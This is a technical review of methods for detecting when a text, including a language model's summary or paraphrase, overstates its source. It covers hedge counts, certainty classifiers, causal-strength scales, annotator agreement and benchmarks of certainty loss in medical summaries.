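# Automatically Detecting When a Model's Output Claims More Than Its Source

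## What it means for an output to claim more than its source

Exaggeration detection is the task of automatically finding where a text makes a stronger claim than its source. Interest in it began with press releases about health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) found exaggerated statements in a third or more of the releases in its sample. The same question now arises for language models, which people use to paraphrase, simplify and summarise scientific and medical text. Most of the models tested in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raised the certainty of such text more often than they lowered it.

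The *source* is the text that a model or writer starts from, and the *output* is the text they produce from it. *Claim strength* is how much a sentence commits its author to. It includes certainty, causal force and *scope*, meaning the people, conditions and times the claim is supposed to apply to. An output *exaggerates* when its claim is stronger than the source's and *downplays* when it is weaker.

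Take this invented source sentence:

> In 200 men over 65, drug X was associated with fewer falls and may reduce fracture risk.

Each output below makes one kind of change to it.

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | In 200 men over 65, drug X was associated with fewer falls and reduces fracture risk. |
| Association turned into cause | In 200 men over 65, drug X led to fewer falls and may reduce fracture risk. |
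| Widened scope | In older people, drug X was associated with fewer falls and may reduce fracture risk. |
| Added advice | In 200 men over 65, drug X was associated with fewer falls and may reduce fracture risk. Men over 65 should ask their doctor about it. |

### Kinds of strengthening

A *hedge* is a word that weakens commitment, such as "may" or "suggests"; a *booster*, such as "proves" or "clearly", strengthens it. Deleting "may" raises a sentence's *expressed certainty*, which is how sure it sounds to a reader. A sentence can also express a great deal of doubt without a hedge word. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), which used trained annotators to rate scientific findings, gives the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". It also divides certainty into six aspects: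 number, extent, probability, framing, condition and suggestion. A sentence can be exact about a number but doubtful about a probability. Condition and suggestion overlap with what other researchers classify as scope and advice, so "certainty" scores from different datasets do not measure quite the same thing.

Sumner and colleagues rated causal force on a seven-step scale. The two lowest steps are for texts that state no relationship and texts that deny one. In their example of the other five, wine "is associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it and finally "increases" it. The dropped-hedge output also ranks higher on this scale than its source, because "may reduce" is a conditional causal claim and "reduces" is an unconditional one. Dropping a hedge from a causal verb raises both certainty and causal force, so a detector built for either could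 reasonably flag the sentence.

Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) call widened scope "generalization" in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*. In one of their examples, a result about type 2 diabetes in seniors becomes a result about everyone with diabetes. Sumner and colleagues tracked a more drastic case, in which press releases present studies on mice or cells as findings about people.

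Advice is different because it can go beyond the source while the original claim stays word for word the same. A detector that only compares matching claims then has nothing in the source to compare the advice with. Sometimes the output only changes who the advice is for. *Determining the Credibility of Science Communication* (Augenstein, 2021) shows an abstract recommending that manufacturers stop adding sugar to juice drinks, next to a press release advising parents to dilute their children's juice.

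Wührl and colleagues also rate sensationalism, or language meant to provoke an emotional reaction. Sensational language doesn't necessarily commit its author to a stronger claim, so it falls outside claim strength as defined here. In their opening example, a paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' unhealthy dieting. The news version suggested that parents' talk about weight "could" cause eating disorders in kids. It made a broader and more causal claim, but with less certainty. A single number for claim strength would have to combine these changes, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

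### Truth, evidence and a model's own confidence

If a large trial later shows that drug X does prevent fractures, the output that dropped the hedge will be true, but it will still have exaggerated its source. A faithful paraphrase of a mistaken paper is false but doesn't exaggerate. This is why Sumner and colleagues could use the published paper as their baseline without assuming it was right. They added that their counts were probably too low because many papers already exaggerate.

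Whether an output matches its source is a separate question from whether the evidence supports the claim. If the drug X study only recorded who happened to take the drug, "may reduce fracture risk" might already overstate the evidence, and an output that repeated the phrase would overstate it too, despite matching its source exactly. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether claims in the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers go further than the results in the body of the same papers support, and notes that overstated claims are rarely outright false. The two questions overlap when the source is a whole paper, because the source then includes the evidence.

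The third confusion is with *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are correct. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) test a related property, whether a given hedge goes with a stable level of the model's internal confidence. They sample several answers to the same question, count how many contradict a given sentence, and treat the result as the model's internal confidence in that sentence. This test doesn't use a source text. A model that paraphrases the drug X sentence should write "may" no matter how confident it is about drug X.

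Models do not seem more likely to strengthen claims they already believe. Belem and colleagues elicited models' beliefs about scientific findings and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1) between those beliefs and the direction and size of the change in the rewrites. This is one experiment on one dataset, but it gives no reason to hope that better calibration would also stop models from exaggerating.

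The literature's use of the word "calibration" is confusing here. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for model judges, with questions under the heading "Certainty Calibration" about whether a summary omits hedges or presents a hypothesis as an established fact. These questions compare a summary with its source. A model could do badly on them and still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, which is that its confidence matches how often it is right.

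### Two ways to state the task

Wright and Augenstein (2021) set out both formulations in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*. In the first, a model reads the source and the output together and predicts whether the output downplays, matches, or exaggerates what the source says. Training this model requires pairs of texts labelled for exaggeration, which are scarce because news articles seldom link to the paper they describe and labelling requires expertise.

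In the second formulation a model scores each text alone, and the detector compares the scores. Wright and Augenstein use four levels of causal strength (no relation, correlation, conditional cause, cause) and look at which text has the higher level. Belem and colleagues write the continuous version for certainty:

shift = c(output) − c(source)

Here c is a text's expressed certainty, between 0 and 1. A positive shift is inflation, and a negative shift is deflation. If the fracture claim scored 0.5 with "may" and 0.9 without it, the shift would be +0.4. Training data are much easier to find because any sentence with a strength label can be used, and the abstracts and press releases don't have to cover the same studies.

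Wright and Augenstein compared the two approaches directly. With 200 training sentences in each case, an ordinary supervised classifier scored 0.29 on their main measure (macro-F1, explained below) when it learned from pairs, and 0.49 when it learned to grade single sentences. They acknowledge that the test favors the second approach, because the experts' exaggeration labels also came from comparing two strength grades. Comparing grades can also give the right answer when the grades themselves are wrong. If the source is correlational and the output causal, a classifier that grades them "no relation" and "conditional cause" gets both grades wrong but still correctly labels the output as exaggerating.

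Subtraction has two weaknesses of its own. First, a coarse scale can miss changes in strength. The four-level scale classes both "associated with fewer falls" and "linked to fewer falls" as correlations, and both "might conceivably reduce" and "may well reduce" as conditional causes, so a rewrite from one phrase to the other in either pair registers as no change. Second, a model scoring a text alone has no reference point. Belem and colleagues ran an existing certainty classifier on a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of liver disease processes in a disorder, and then on a version in which the findings "strongly support" it. The scores were 0.997 and 0.999, so the first left almost no room for the second to be higher. They instead estimated the shift directly by showing a judge both texts at once, which returns to the paired reading of the first formulation.

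Both formulations depend on comparing the right claims. The drug X sentence contains two, an association with falls and a hedged causal claim about fractures. Suppose an output consists only of "Drug X may reduce fracture risk." Its causal strength matches that of the fracture claim, but if the detector mistakenly compares it with the falls claim, the output looks like a correlation turned into a conditional causal claim, and the detector raises a false alarm. Wright and Augenstein assume in their labelled data that someone has already found the matching sentences. Finding them automatically is a separate problem. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) reports that even the best pre-trained models of its time had difficulty predicting how similar the information in two reports of a finding was.

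### Measuring a detector against people

*Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are actually exaggerated, and *recall* is the share of exaggerated outputs that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and *macro-F1* averages F1 over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. This averaging matters here because most pairs show no change. In Wright and Augenstein's benchmark, 406 of 663 pairs are labeled "same", so a detector that always answered "same" would be right 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 0.25. Opitz (2024) warns in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that two different formulas are called macro-F1 and that they can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions.

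*Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ) measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical. It is unaffected by a constant gap between their scores, and it is harder to interpret when a short rating scale produces many ties.

*Annotator agreement* is how far human labellers agree beyond chance. James (2026) gives the definitions in *Counting on Consensus*. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two people agree on 60% of items and chance alone would give 45%, their kappa is 0.27. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and ordered scales. For all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

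People without much training agree poorly on how strong a claim is. Wührl and colleagues recruited crowdworkers with a degree in the relevant field or a closely related one, and got a kappa of about 0.2 for causality and for generality, and a rank correlation of 0.44 for certainty. Belem and colleagues found an alpha of about 0.25 when people compared two texts for certainty. Training and detailed rules help a good deal. Pei and Jurgens reached 0.67 after several rounds of practice and discussion, and Sumner and colleagues reached 0.88 with a coding protocol that took three to four hours for each paper with its press release and news stories. But coders who follow a long protocol may agree on how to apply it without reading the sentence as an ordinary reader would.

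Low agreement among annotators limits what a test can show, however good the detector is. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that single annotators also disagree with the majority label. Even a human would therefore get less than a perfect score, and unless we know how much less, we can't tell whether a macro-F1 of 0.6 is poor or close to the best possible. They recommend using their test, which checks whether a model can replace annotators, only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among untrained readers judging claim strength is roughly at that minimum.

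Noise in the labels can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a large set of sentence pairs that people had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Overall, a model agreed with the human majority slightly more (0.72) than the people agreed with each other (0.70). On the pairs where every annotator gave the same label, the model's agreement was 0.83, compared with 1.00 for the people. The model appeared to match people overall because of the disputed pairs. When two people disagree, even a random label agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for agreed and disputed items.

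As James notes, agreement between individual annotators does not set a hard limit on a detector's performance. Averaging many annotators' labels gives a steadier target than any one annotator's, and a detector can track that average better than a typical annotator does. But averaging cannot supply a clear line between a small change and none. *From 'May' to 'Is'* reports labels from three of its authors on 150 pairs that a model generated to raise, lower or preserve the certainty of a finding. Their kappa was about 0.74 on the raised and lowered pairs and 0.22 on the pairs meant to be equal. Such labels can establish whether a detector catches a plain shift in certainty, but they are much weaker evidence about its false alarms, which depend on the pairs where little or nothing has changed.

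## Hedge lists and certainty classifiers

The simplest way to look for a certainty shift is to count the hedges in the source and in the output. If the output has fewer, its writer may have strengthened something. All this takes is a list of words, and researchers often base theirs on the work of the linguist Ken Hyland, who wrote *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998). Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, follow Hyland with a list of ten: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely". Their list gives these counts for the drug X sentence and its four altered versions:

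| Text | Hedges | Hedges per 1,000 words | Hedges if "should" is also on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 59 | 1 |
| Dropped hedge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Association turned into cause | 1 | 63 | 1 |
| Widened scope | 1 | 67 | 1 |
| Added advice | 1 | 38 | 2 |

The count catches the dropped hedge. It doesn't change when the output turns an association into a cause or widens the population, because neither change adds or removes a hedge. In the last row, the extra sentence of advice makes the text longer, so the rate per 1,000 words falls by about a third even though "may" is still there. If the list includes "should", as some do, the advice makes the output look more cautious than its source.

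Rewording a hedge can also cause errors. If the output says that drug X "has the potential to reduce" fracture risk, the count drops to zero and the detector raises a false alarm. The count is also zero for "it is unclear whether drug X reduces fracture risk", which is less certain than the source. Changing "may" to "is likely to" strengthens the claim but leaves the count at one.

### Deciding what is a hedge

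A word on the list isn't always a hedge. For *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) had linguists mark the hedges in more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and biology abstracts. In one of their examples, some fruit-fly larvae "appear" two days after their siblings, and the word expresses no doubt. The word "or" was a hedge in 98% of its uses in the radiology reports, where it typically separates two possible diagnoses, but in only 9% of its uses in the abstracts. Some hedges are phrases that contain no hedge word, such as "raises the question of". "Cannot be excluded" is also a hedge, although it looks like a negation.

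Even trained linguists sometimes disagreed about which words were hedges. Scoring one annotator's marks against the other's gave an F1 of 0.84 for the radiology reports and 0.78 for the full papers.

The annotators also marked the part of the sentence that each hedge applies to. Linguists call this the hedge's scope, but this report uses "span" to avoid confusion with the scope of a claim. In the drug X sentence, the span of "may" is "may reduce fracture risk", and the claim about falls is outside it. When an output drops a hedge, a detector needs the span to identify which claim the hedge weakened in the source. The annotators agreed less on spans than on the hedges themselves. For full papers, the two annotators' F1 on exact spans was 0.63.

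Two years later this corpus became the training data for a competition with 23 teams, described in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010). In the first task, systems had to separate uncertain sentences from factual ones. The best F1 for the uncertain class was 0.86 on biology papers and 0.60 on Wikipedia, where the organizers targeted "weasel" phrases such as "some people claim". The best biology systems labeled words in sequence, using the neighboring words to decide whether each was part of a hedge. In the second task, systems had to find the hedges and their spans, and the best F1 was 0.57. One misplaced comma at the edge of a span counted as an error.

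Neural networks have since improved on the Wikipedia figure. *''You should probably read this''* (2024) cites an F1 of 0.68 for an early neural network and further gains from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers also continue to work on hand-built patterns, as in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025).

The 0.86 is less encouraging for detecting exaggeration than it looks. The competition labeled a sentence uncertain if it contained at least one marked hedge, so the score measures how well systems recognize hedges, not how certain a reader would find the sentence. The label is also yes or no, which is coarser than the four causal levels, so a detector that compared the labels of source and output would catch a strengthened claim only if the output had no hedges left.

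### Counting hedges across thousands of papers

Mistakes about single words matter less when comparing large collections of text, because they may affect both collections about equally. Jang and colleagues collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 and compared abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate", "prove" and "outperform" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25. The mix of conferences differs between the two periods, but hedging also fell at the two conferences with papers from both periods, by 31% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR.

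Hedges were rare to begin with, so the percentage drop amounts to a small absolute change. With abstracts averaging 177 words, the fall is from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The effect size was −0.08, meaning that if you drew one abstract at random from each period, the earlier one would be more hedged only 8 percentage points more often than the later one. With this many papers, even a difference this small is very unlikely to be due to chance.

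It is unclear whether language models caused the decline in hedging. Jang and colleagues think the pattern fits models removing caution from abstracts. They argue that if research norms had changed instead, assertive words would have become more common as well. This isn't very convincing, because researchers could easily hedge less without writing "prove" more often. The study doesn't measure which abstracts a model helped to write. It also compares only two periods, so a decline that began before ChatGPT or a shift towards topics that need fewer hedges would look much the same.

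Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share held for the whole later period, the modified abstracts would have had to lose practically all their hedges to account for a 22.8% fall. The true share may well be higher in machine learning and in 2025, which would make language models a more plausible explanation.

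The count also involves no source texts. An abstract with fewer hedges may claim more than its paper supports, or it may only leave out hedges that the results don't require. Telling these cases apart requires comparing each abstract with the results in its paper.

### Rating the certainty of a whole sentence

Pei and Jurgens tested how well hedge counts and trained models could predict their annotators' certainty ratings. The annotators also labelled the six aspects of certainty, which the table illustrates with invented phrases about drug X.

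| Aspect | What the certainty is about | An uncertain example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A specific quantity | About 200 men took part |
| Extent | A proportion, or the size of a change | Somewhat fewer falls |
| Probability | Whether something happens or is related to something else | May reduce fracture risk |
| Framing | How the writer presents the finding | We suspect that drug X reduces fracture risk |
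| Condition | What the finding depends on | Would reduce fracture risk if patients could tolerate a higher dose |
| Suggestion | What people should do next | Older men should perhaps consider drug X |

Most scientific sentences sound certain, and a random sample would contain few that express doubt, so Pei and Jurgens chose their 2,200 findings in three stages. The first 1,000 came equally from news stories and abstracts, and half of them contained a hedge from Hyland's list. The next 1,000 were cases that were difficult for an early model or seemed likely to involve the rarer aspects. The last 200 were a random sample.

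Annotators rated each sentence's certainty on a six-point scale. They also recorded whether each aspect was present and whether its wording was certain or uncertain. In the first stage, at least two people rated each sentence and three people labelled the aspects. Agreement was 0.67 for whole sentences and averaged 0.57 for the aspects. The total number of labels implies that every finding in the later stages had only one annotator per task, including the 200 random findings, which are the most realistic test of a detector. Some of the error in the results below therefore probably comes from the ratings.

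The correlation between the number of hedges and the rated certainty was 0.55, so the count explains about 30% of the variation. It would probably explain less in ordinary text, where most sentences have no hedges and would get the same count. The "further research is necessary" sentence contains no word from the list, yet annotators rated its certainty at only 1.5. A sentence about liquid-repellent surfaces contains four, but its rating was 4.0. Two of the four are the word "apparent", which in that field is part of a technical term for an angle.

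Pei and Jurgens then trained several models to predict the ratings. A linear regression on the frequency of each hedge word had a correlation of −0.02 with the human ratings, no better than guessing. A regression on all the words and short phrases in the sentence reached 0.55, and SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on scientific papers, reached 0.63. On the random findings alone, these two correlations fell to 0.44 and 0.57. RoBERTa, pre-trained on general text, did almost as well as SciBERT, so scientific pre-training made little difference.

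The −0.02 is strange, because a plain count of hedges correlates with certainty at 0.55, and a model that can weight each hedge separately ought to do reasonably well. Pei and Jurgens attribute the result to the small share of random findings that contain hedges. But the correlation was also −0.02 on the full test set, which includes a tenth of the findings from the earlier stages, where hedges were common by design. Something may have gone wrong in fitting the model. Either way, this figure is not good evidence that hedge words carry no information. The comparison between 0.55 for all words and 0.63 for SciBERT is more useful, and it suggests that a fairly crude model can achieve most of SciBERT's correlation.

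A correlation of 0.57 is good enough to compare the averages of large groups, but much less useful for comparing one source with one output. The model explains about a third of the variation in ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so its typical error is √(1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.82 standard deviations. Subtracting one score from the other combines two errors. If the errors were independent, the typical error in the shift would be √2 × 0.82 ≈ 1.2 standard deviations, which is more than the spread of the ratings.

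When the output closely paraphrases the source, the errors on the two texts should partly cancel, since the texts share most of their words. But Belem and colleagues found that existing classifiers also tend to miss real increases in certainty.

The aspect labels could in principle show what changed. SciBERT's F1 for them averaged 0.66, though it was poor at recognizing uncertain conditions and erratic on uncertain suggestions, both of which were rare in the training data. The labels matter because some aspects affect the overall rating much more than others. Sentences with doubt about a probability or a suggestion got much lower ratings, while doubt about a number or an extent made little difference. Changing "about 200 men" to "200 men" would therefore hardly affect an overall certainty score, and probably only a system that checked numbers separately would detect the change.

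### Do news stories sound more certain than abstracts?

Pei and Jurgens applied their best SciBERT model to 6,586 findings, each matched between a paper's abstract and a news story about the paper. They found that the news versions were slightly less certain than the abstracts, even after adjusting for field, journal, sentence length and readability. This is surprising given the history of complaints that science journalism overstates findings.

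The difference was 0.03 points on the six-point scale, with a standard error of 0.01. It was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but so small that minor flaws in the method could have produced it.

The first possible flaw is in how they extracted the findings. They kept whole sentences from abstracts, but from news stories they kept only the clauses that followed phrases such as "found that" and "suggests that." "The study suggests that drug X reduces fractures" would therefore lose its hedge in a news story but keep it in an abstract. This would make the news look more certain, but they found the opposite. However, cutting "the trial showed that" removes a sign of confidence and could make the news look less certain, so the net effect depends on which verbs journalists use most.

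The extraction does more damage to Pei and Jurgens' secondary finding, that abstracts contain more certain framing and that journalists tend to leave out the researchers' own doubts. Framing consists of phrases like "we conclude that" and "we suspect that," and the extraction deletes them from the news versions no matter what the journalist wrote.

The method also filters out the news sentences most likely to exaggerate. A headline like "Drug X prevents fractures" has no reporting verb, so it never enters the data. Pei and Jurgens dropped paragraphs containing quotations. They matched a news finding to an abstract only if the two shared at least three words, not counting very common ones, and if the shared words made up more than 30% of the distinct words in the pair. A finding that a journalist rewrote freely would fail this test, so the remaining news sentences mostly stay close to the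 abstract's wording.

Wrong matches are another concern, since only 63 of the 70 pairs that Pei and Jurgens checked by hand were about the same finding. If that 10% error rate is typical, and the news sentences in the mismatched pairs happened to be 0.3 points less certain than the abstract sentences, the mismatches alone would create the entire difference. In one printed pair, the news sentence says that long-term use of a type of acid-reducing drug may increase the risk of hip fracture, while the abstract reports an increased risk only with short-term use. A certainty model would record the news story's factual error as a loss of confidence.

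That pair is one of 15 that Pei and Jurgens present as a random sample. In all 15, the news version contains "may" or "might" and the abstract version does not. If this pattern were typical, the average difference would be far larger than 0.03, so the sample is very unlikely to be representative.

A consistent classifier error could explain the result. Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but consistently underrating the certainty of news prose by 0.03 points would be enough. Pei and Jurgens report one correlation for news and abstracts together, which can't rule this out. The model also reads only the first 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each finding. If abstract sentences run longer than news sentences, it will miss more of the qualifications at their ends and overrate their certainty.

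The evidence that journalists play down certainty is weak. The data make it unlikely that news sentences modelled closely on an abstract are, on average, much more certain than the abstract. But the average difference would also be near zero if half the journalists exaggerated and half were too cautious. Some of the apparent caution may be rounding. News findings were more often uncertain about numbers, and Pei and Jurgens suggest that journalists may be replacing exact figures with rounded ones, marked "roughly", to make them easier to read.

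Comparing abstracts only with each other avoids the problem of uneven extraction. Pei and Jurgens examined 265,758 findings from abstracts and found that those in lower-impact journals and those by larger teams sounded more certain.

### Tying each hedge to its claim

A single score for a sentence can stay the same when one claim becomes more certain and another becomes less certain. Suppose a model rewrites the drug X sentence as "drug X may have been associated with fewer falls and reduces fracture risk". The hedge count is still one, but the fracture claim is no longer hedged. To catch this, a detector has to record which claim each hedge modifies.

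Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, do this for medical records, where the difference between "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can decide whether a patient gets another scan or immediate treatment. Their benchmark has 1,200 documents, 200 from each of six kinds of hospital text, and 9,184 pairs of a cue and a target. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the cue is "cannot be excluded" and the target is "pulmonary embolism". The cues fall into five levels:

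- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probable ("likely")
- possible ("may represent")
- indeterminate ("unclear")
- not asserted, only under investigation ("rule out")

Du and colleagues extracted the pairs with rules. A program searches each sentence for a phrase from a list, takes the words before or after the phrase as the target, and looks for a matching concept in a medical dictionary. They avoided language models at this stage so that they wouldn't be testing models on labels that a similar model had produced. Two authors with medical backgrounds checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct on average, with a kappa of 0.61.

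They then had three models from 2025 process the documents in two ways, as a handoff summary for another clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. Three rates matter most:

- **Retention** is the share of all source targets that still appear in the output.
- **Preservation** is the share of retained targets that have the same level of certainty as in the source.
- **Collapse** is the share of retained targets whose cue has gone, leaving a definite statement.

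Two further rates measure partial shifts towards certainty and shifts away from it. Each model ran once with a plain prompt and once with a guarded prompt, which told it to use only information in the source and not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. Each cell below gives the plain-prompt result, then the guarded-prompt result.

| Model and task | Retention (%) | Preservation (%) | Collapse (%) |
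|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55 → 68 | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50 → 62 | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53 → 59 | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33 → 37 | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 47 → 48 | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48 → 51 | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 |

With the plain prompt, every model preserved the level of certainty for fewer than half of the targets it kept. The guarded prompt helped in all six cases, more with summaries than with patient versions. Even in the best case, Claude's guarded summaries, only about 42% of the source pairs made it into the output with their certainty intact (0.68 × 0.63). BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, stayed between 82% and 86% throughout, so it would have been little help in detecting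 these losses.

Du and colleagues conclude that the errors are mostly shifts towards certainty. Shifts in the other direction affected only about 1% to 2% of retained targets. This is partly because the benchmark has no level for "definitely present", since a plain statement such as "the patient has pneumonia" contains no cue to extract. If a model changed that sentence to "the patient may have pneumonia", the benchmark would not record it. The figures therefore measure how often models lose hedges and negations, but not how often they add hedges to definite findings.

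Rewording is a bigger problem. Du and colleagues explain that they looked for targets in the outputs partly by checking for different names for the same medical concept, but they don't explain how they recognized a cue that the model had reworded. If they used the same lists as for the source, many faithful outputs would have failed. The list for absent conditions contains "no", "no evidence of", "denies" and six similar entries, but not the word "not". If a patient version turned "no evidence of pneumonia" into "the scan did not show pneumonia", the check would find a target but no cue, and would count the sentence as a definite statement that the patient has pneumonia.

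This could have a large effect because plain negations make up 35% of the benchmark. If they were also 35% of the retained targets and the matching missed every one, they alone would produce a collapse rate of 35%, compared with the 38% to 45% observed under the plain prompt. The matching is surely not that bad, since a summary for clinicians will often repeat "no evidence of" word for word. Still, the patient versions, which change the wording most, also score worst. Between 7% and 16% of retained targets don't fall under preservation, collapse or either kind of partial shift, and this unexplained share is also largest for the patient versions.

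Rewording also makes the guarded prompt's effect harder to measure. The prompt asks the model to keep the source's meaning and level of detail as closely as possible, which probably encourages copying, and copied cues are easy to match against a list. Some of the 7- to 19-point gain in preservation may therefore come from outputs that are easier to score.

Errors in the extracted pairs are unlikely to explain the low scores by themselves. Even if the 18% of pairs that the reviewers rejected could never count as preserved, a perfect rewriter would still score about 82%, and the best result was 63%. The models probably do remove many hedges, but finding out how many would require checking the outputs by hand and counting negations and hedges separately.

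A language model that reads each cue in context could handle rewording better than a list. Du and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 short passages from the source documents, 100 for each level. The model's choice matched the rule-based label 78% of the time. Some of those labels are wrong, so its true accuracy could be higher or lower. It did best on absent conditions, with an F1 of 0.95, and worst on "possible", with 0.67.

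Du and colleagues take this as a sign that models can recognize uncertainty but don't prioritize it when they rewrite. That seems plausible, although finding one cue in a short passage is easier than tracking many in a long document. When they had the model label two to five passages together, its F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.76 for "possible" and from 0.72 to 0.83 for "probable", perhaps because it could compare each phrase with the other passages.

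## Causal-language detectors and the exaggeration datasets

Causal-language detectors grade how strong a causal claim the source and the output each make, and compare the grades. They are meant to catch changes such as "was associated with fewer falls" becoming "led to fewer falls", which a hedge count can't detect because no hedge is removed. Most use some version of the scale that Sumner and colleagues devised for coding press releases by hand.

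### Counting exaggeration by hand

Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. For causal claims, they used only observational studies, which record what people do without intervening and so rarely establish a cause. They compared the strongest statement in the release's headline and first two sentences with the strongest statement in the paper's abstract and discussion. This test is lenient because a release counts as exaggerated only if it goes beyond the strongest statement in either part of the paper.

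*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. Two people coded every release, up from about a quarter in the original study.

| Change from paper to press release | 2011 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger causal claim | 33% of 182 | 27% of 154 |
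| New or more direct advice | 40% of 213 | 51% of 74 |
| Animal or cell study presented as being about people | 36% of 105 | 21% of 117 |

These are percentages of the releases in which each kind of exaggeration could occur. In 2011, for example, 85 releases had exaggerated advice, which is 40% of the 213 cases in which the paper, the release or the news gave any advice, but 18% of the full sample.

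The drop from 33% to 27% for causal claims is within the margin of error. The drop for animal studies is larger, and Bratton and colleagues think it was probably caused by an agreement among British institutions to be more open about animal research. Releases that mention the animals are less likely to read as if the study was about people.

The advice figures are the least reliable. In the 2011 sample, news stories exaggerated advice much more often when the press release had done so (58%) than when it had not (17%). In the later sample the pattern disappeared (49% against 60%). Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the problem. They wanted to catch cases such as a press officer responding to a study that links chocolate to a lower risk of disease by advising people to eat more of it, but the coding scheme also counts a warning not to eat too much.

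Causal claims gave much steadier results. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The later figures were 82% and 16%. The classifiers that followed cover causal claims but not advice.

### Seven levels, four levels and what readers notice

Li, Zhang and Yu (2017), in *An NLP Analysis of Exaggerated Claims in Science News*, were the first to try to predict these grades automatically. Of about 1,700 claims graded on the seven levels, half were at the top level and only two were at the bottom, so Li and colleagues dropped the bottom level and merged others to leave four. They grouped "can reduce" with "may reduce", partly because earlier research suggested that science journalists don't distinguish the two.

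Other researchers divide the levels differently. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, also use four levels, but they count "can reduce" as a direct causal claim. Adams and colleagues (2017) studied which phrases readers tell apart. Bratton and colleagues report that readers did not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase", so Adams and colleagues merged all three.

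| Original seven levels | Example | Four levels (2017) | Four levels (2020) | Reader-based levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | Many older men take drug X | Dropped | Not a claim | None mentioned |
| No relationship | Drug X was not associated with falls | No relationship | Correlation | No relationship |
| Correlation | Drug X was associated with fewer falls | Correlation | Correlation | Merged level |
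| Ambiguous | Drug X was linked to fewer falls | Correlation | Correlation | Merged level |
| Conditional cause | Drug X may reduce falls | Conditional cause | Conditional cause | Merged level |
| "Can" | Drug X can reduce falls | Conditional cause | Direct cause | "Can" |
| Cause | Drug X reduces falls | Cause | Direct cause | Cause |

Suppose a paper says drug X "may reduce" falls and the press release says it "can reduce" them. This counts as exaggeration under every version except the 2017 one. If the paper says "can reduce" and the release says "reduces", it counts as exaggeration under every version except the 2020 one.

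The choice of scale greatly affects the totals. Yu and colleagues note that when Adams and colleagues regraded the 2011 press releases with the reader-based levels, the share with exaggerated causal claims fell from 33% to 19%, so about two fifths of the original exaggerations only swapped one phrase for another that readers don't reliably tell apart. *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a randomised trial of changes to press releases, uses only two categories, "strongly causal" and "cautious". Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018), in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, used five for German medical news.

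Readers may infer causation even from careful wording. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) found that people who read "X was associated with a higher risk of Y" tended to infer that X causes Y. They tended to infer the reverse, that Y causes X, from the shorter "X is associated with Y".

A scale based on wording still seems better for checking a paraphrase. A model that changes "was associated with" to "may reduce" has added a causal hypothesis that the source didn't state, even if many readers had already inferred one. But the reader studies are a good reason to treat this as a smaller error than a change to "reduces", and a detector that reports only "exaggerated" or "not exaggerated" can't distinguish the two.

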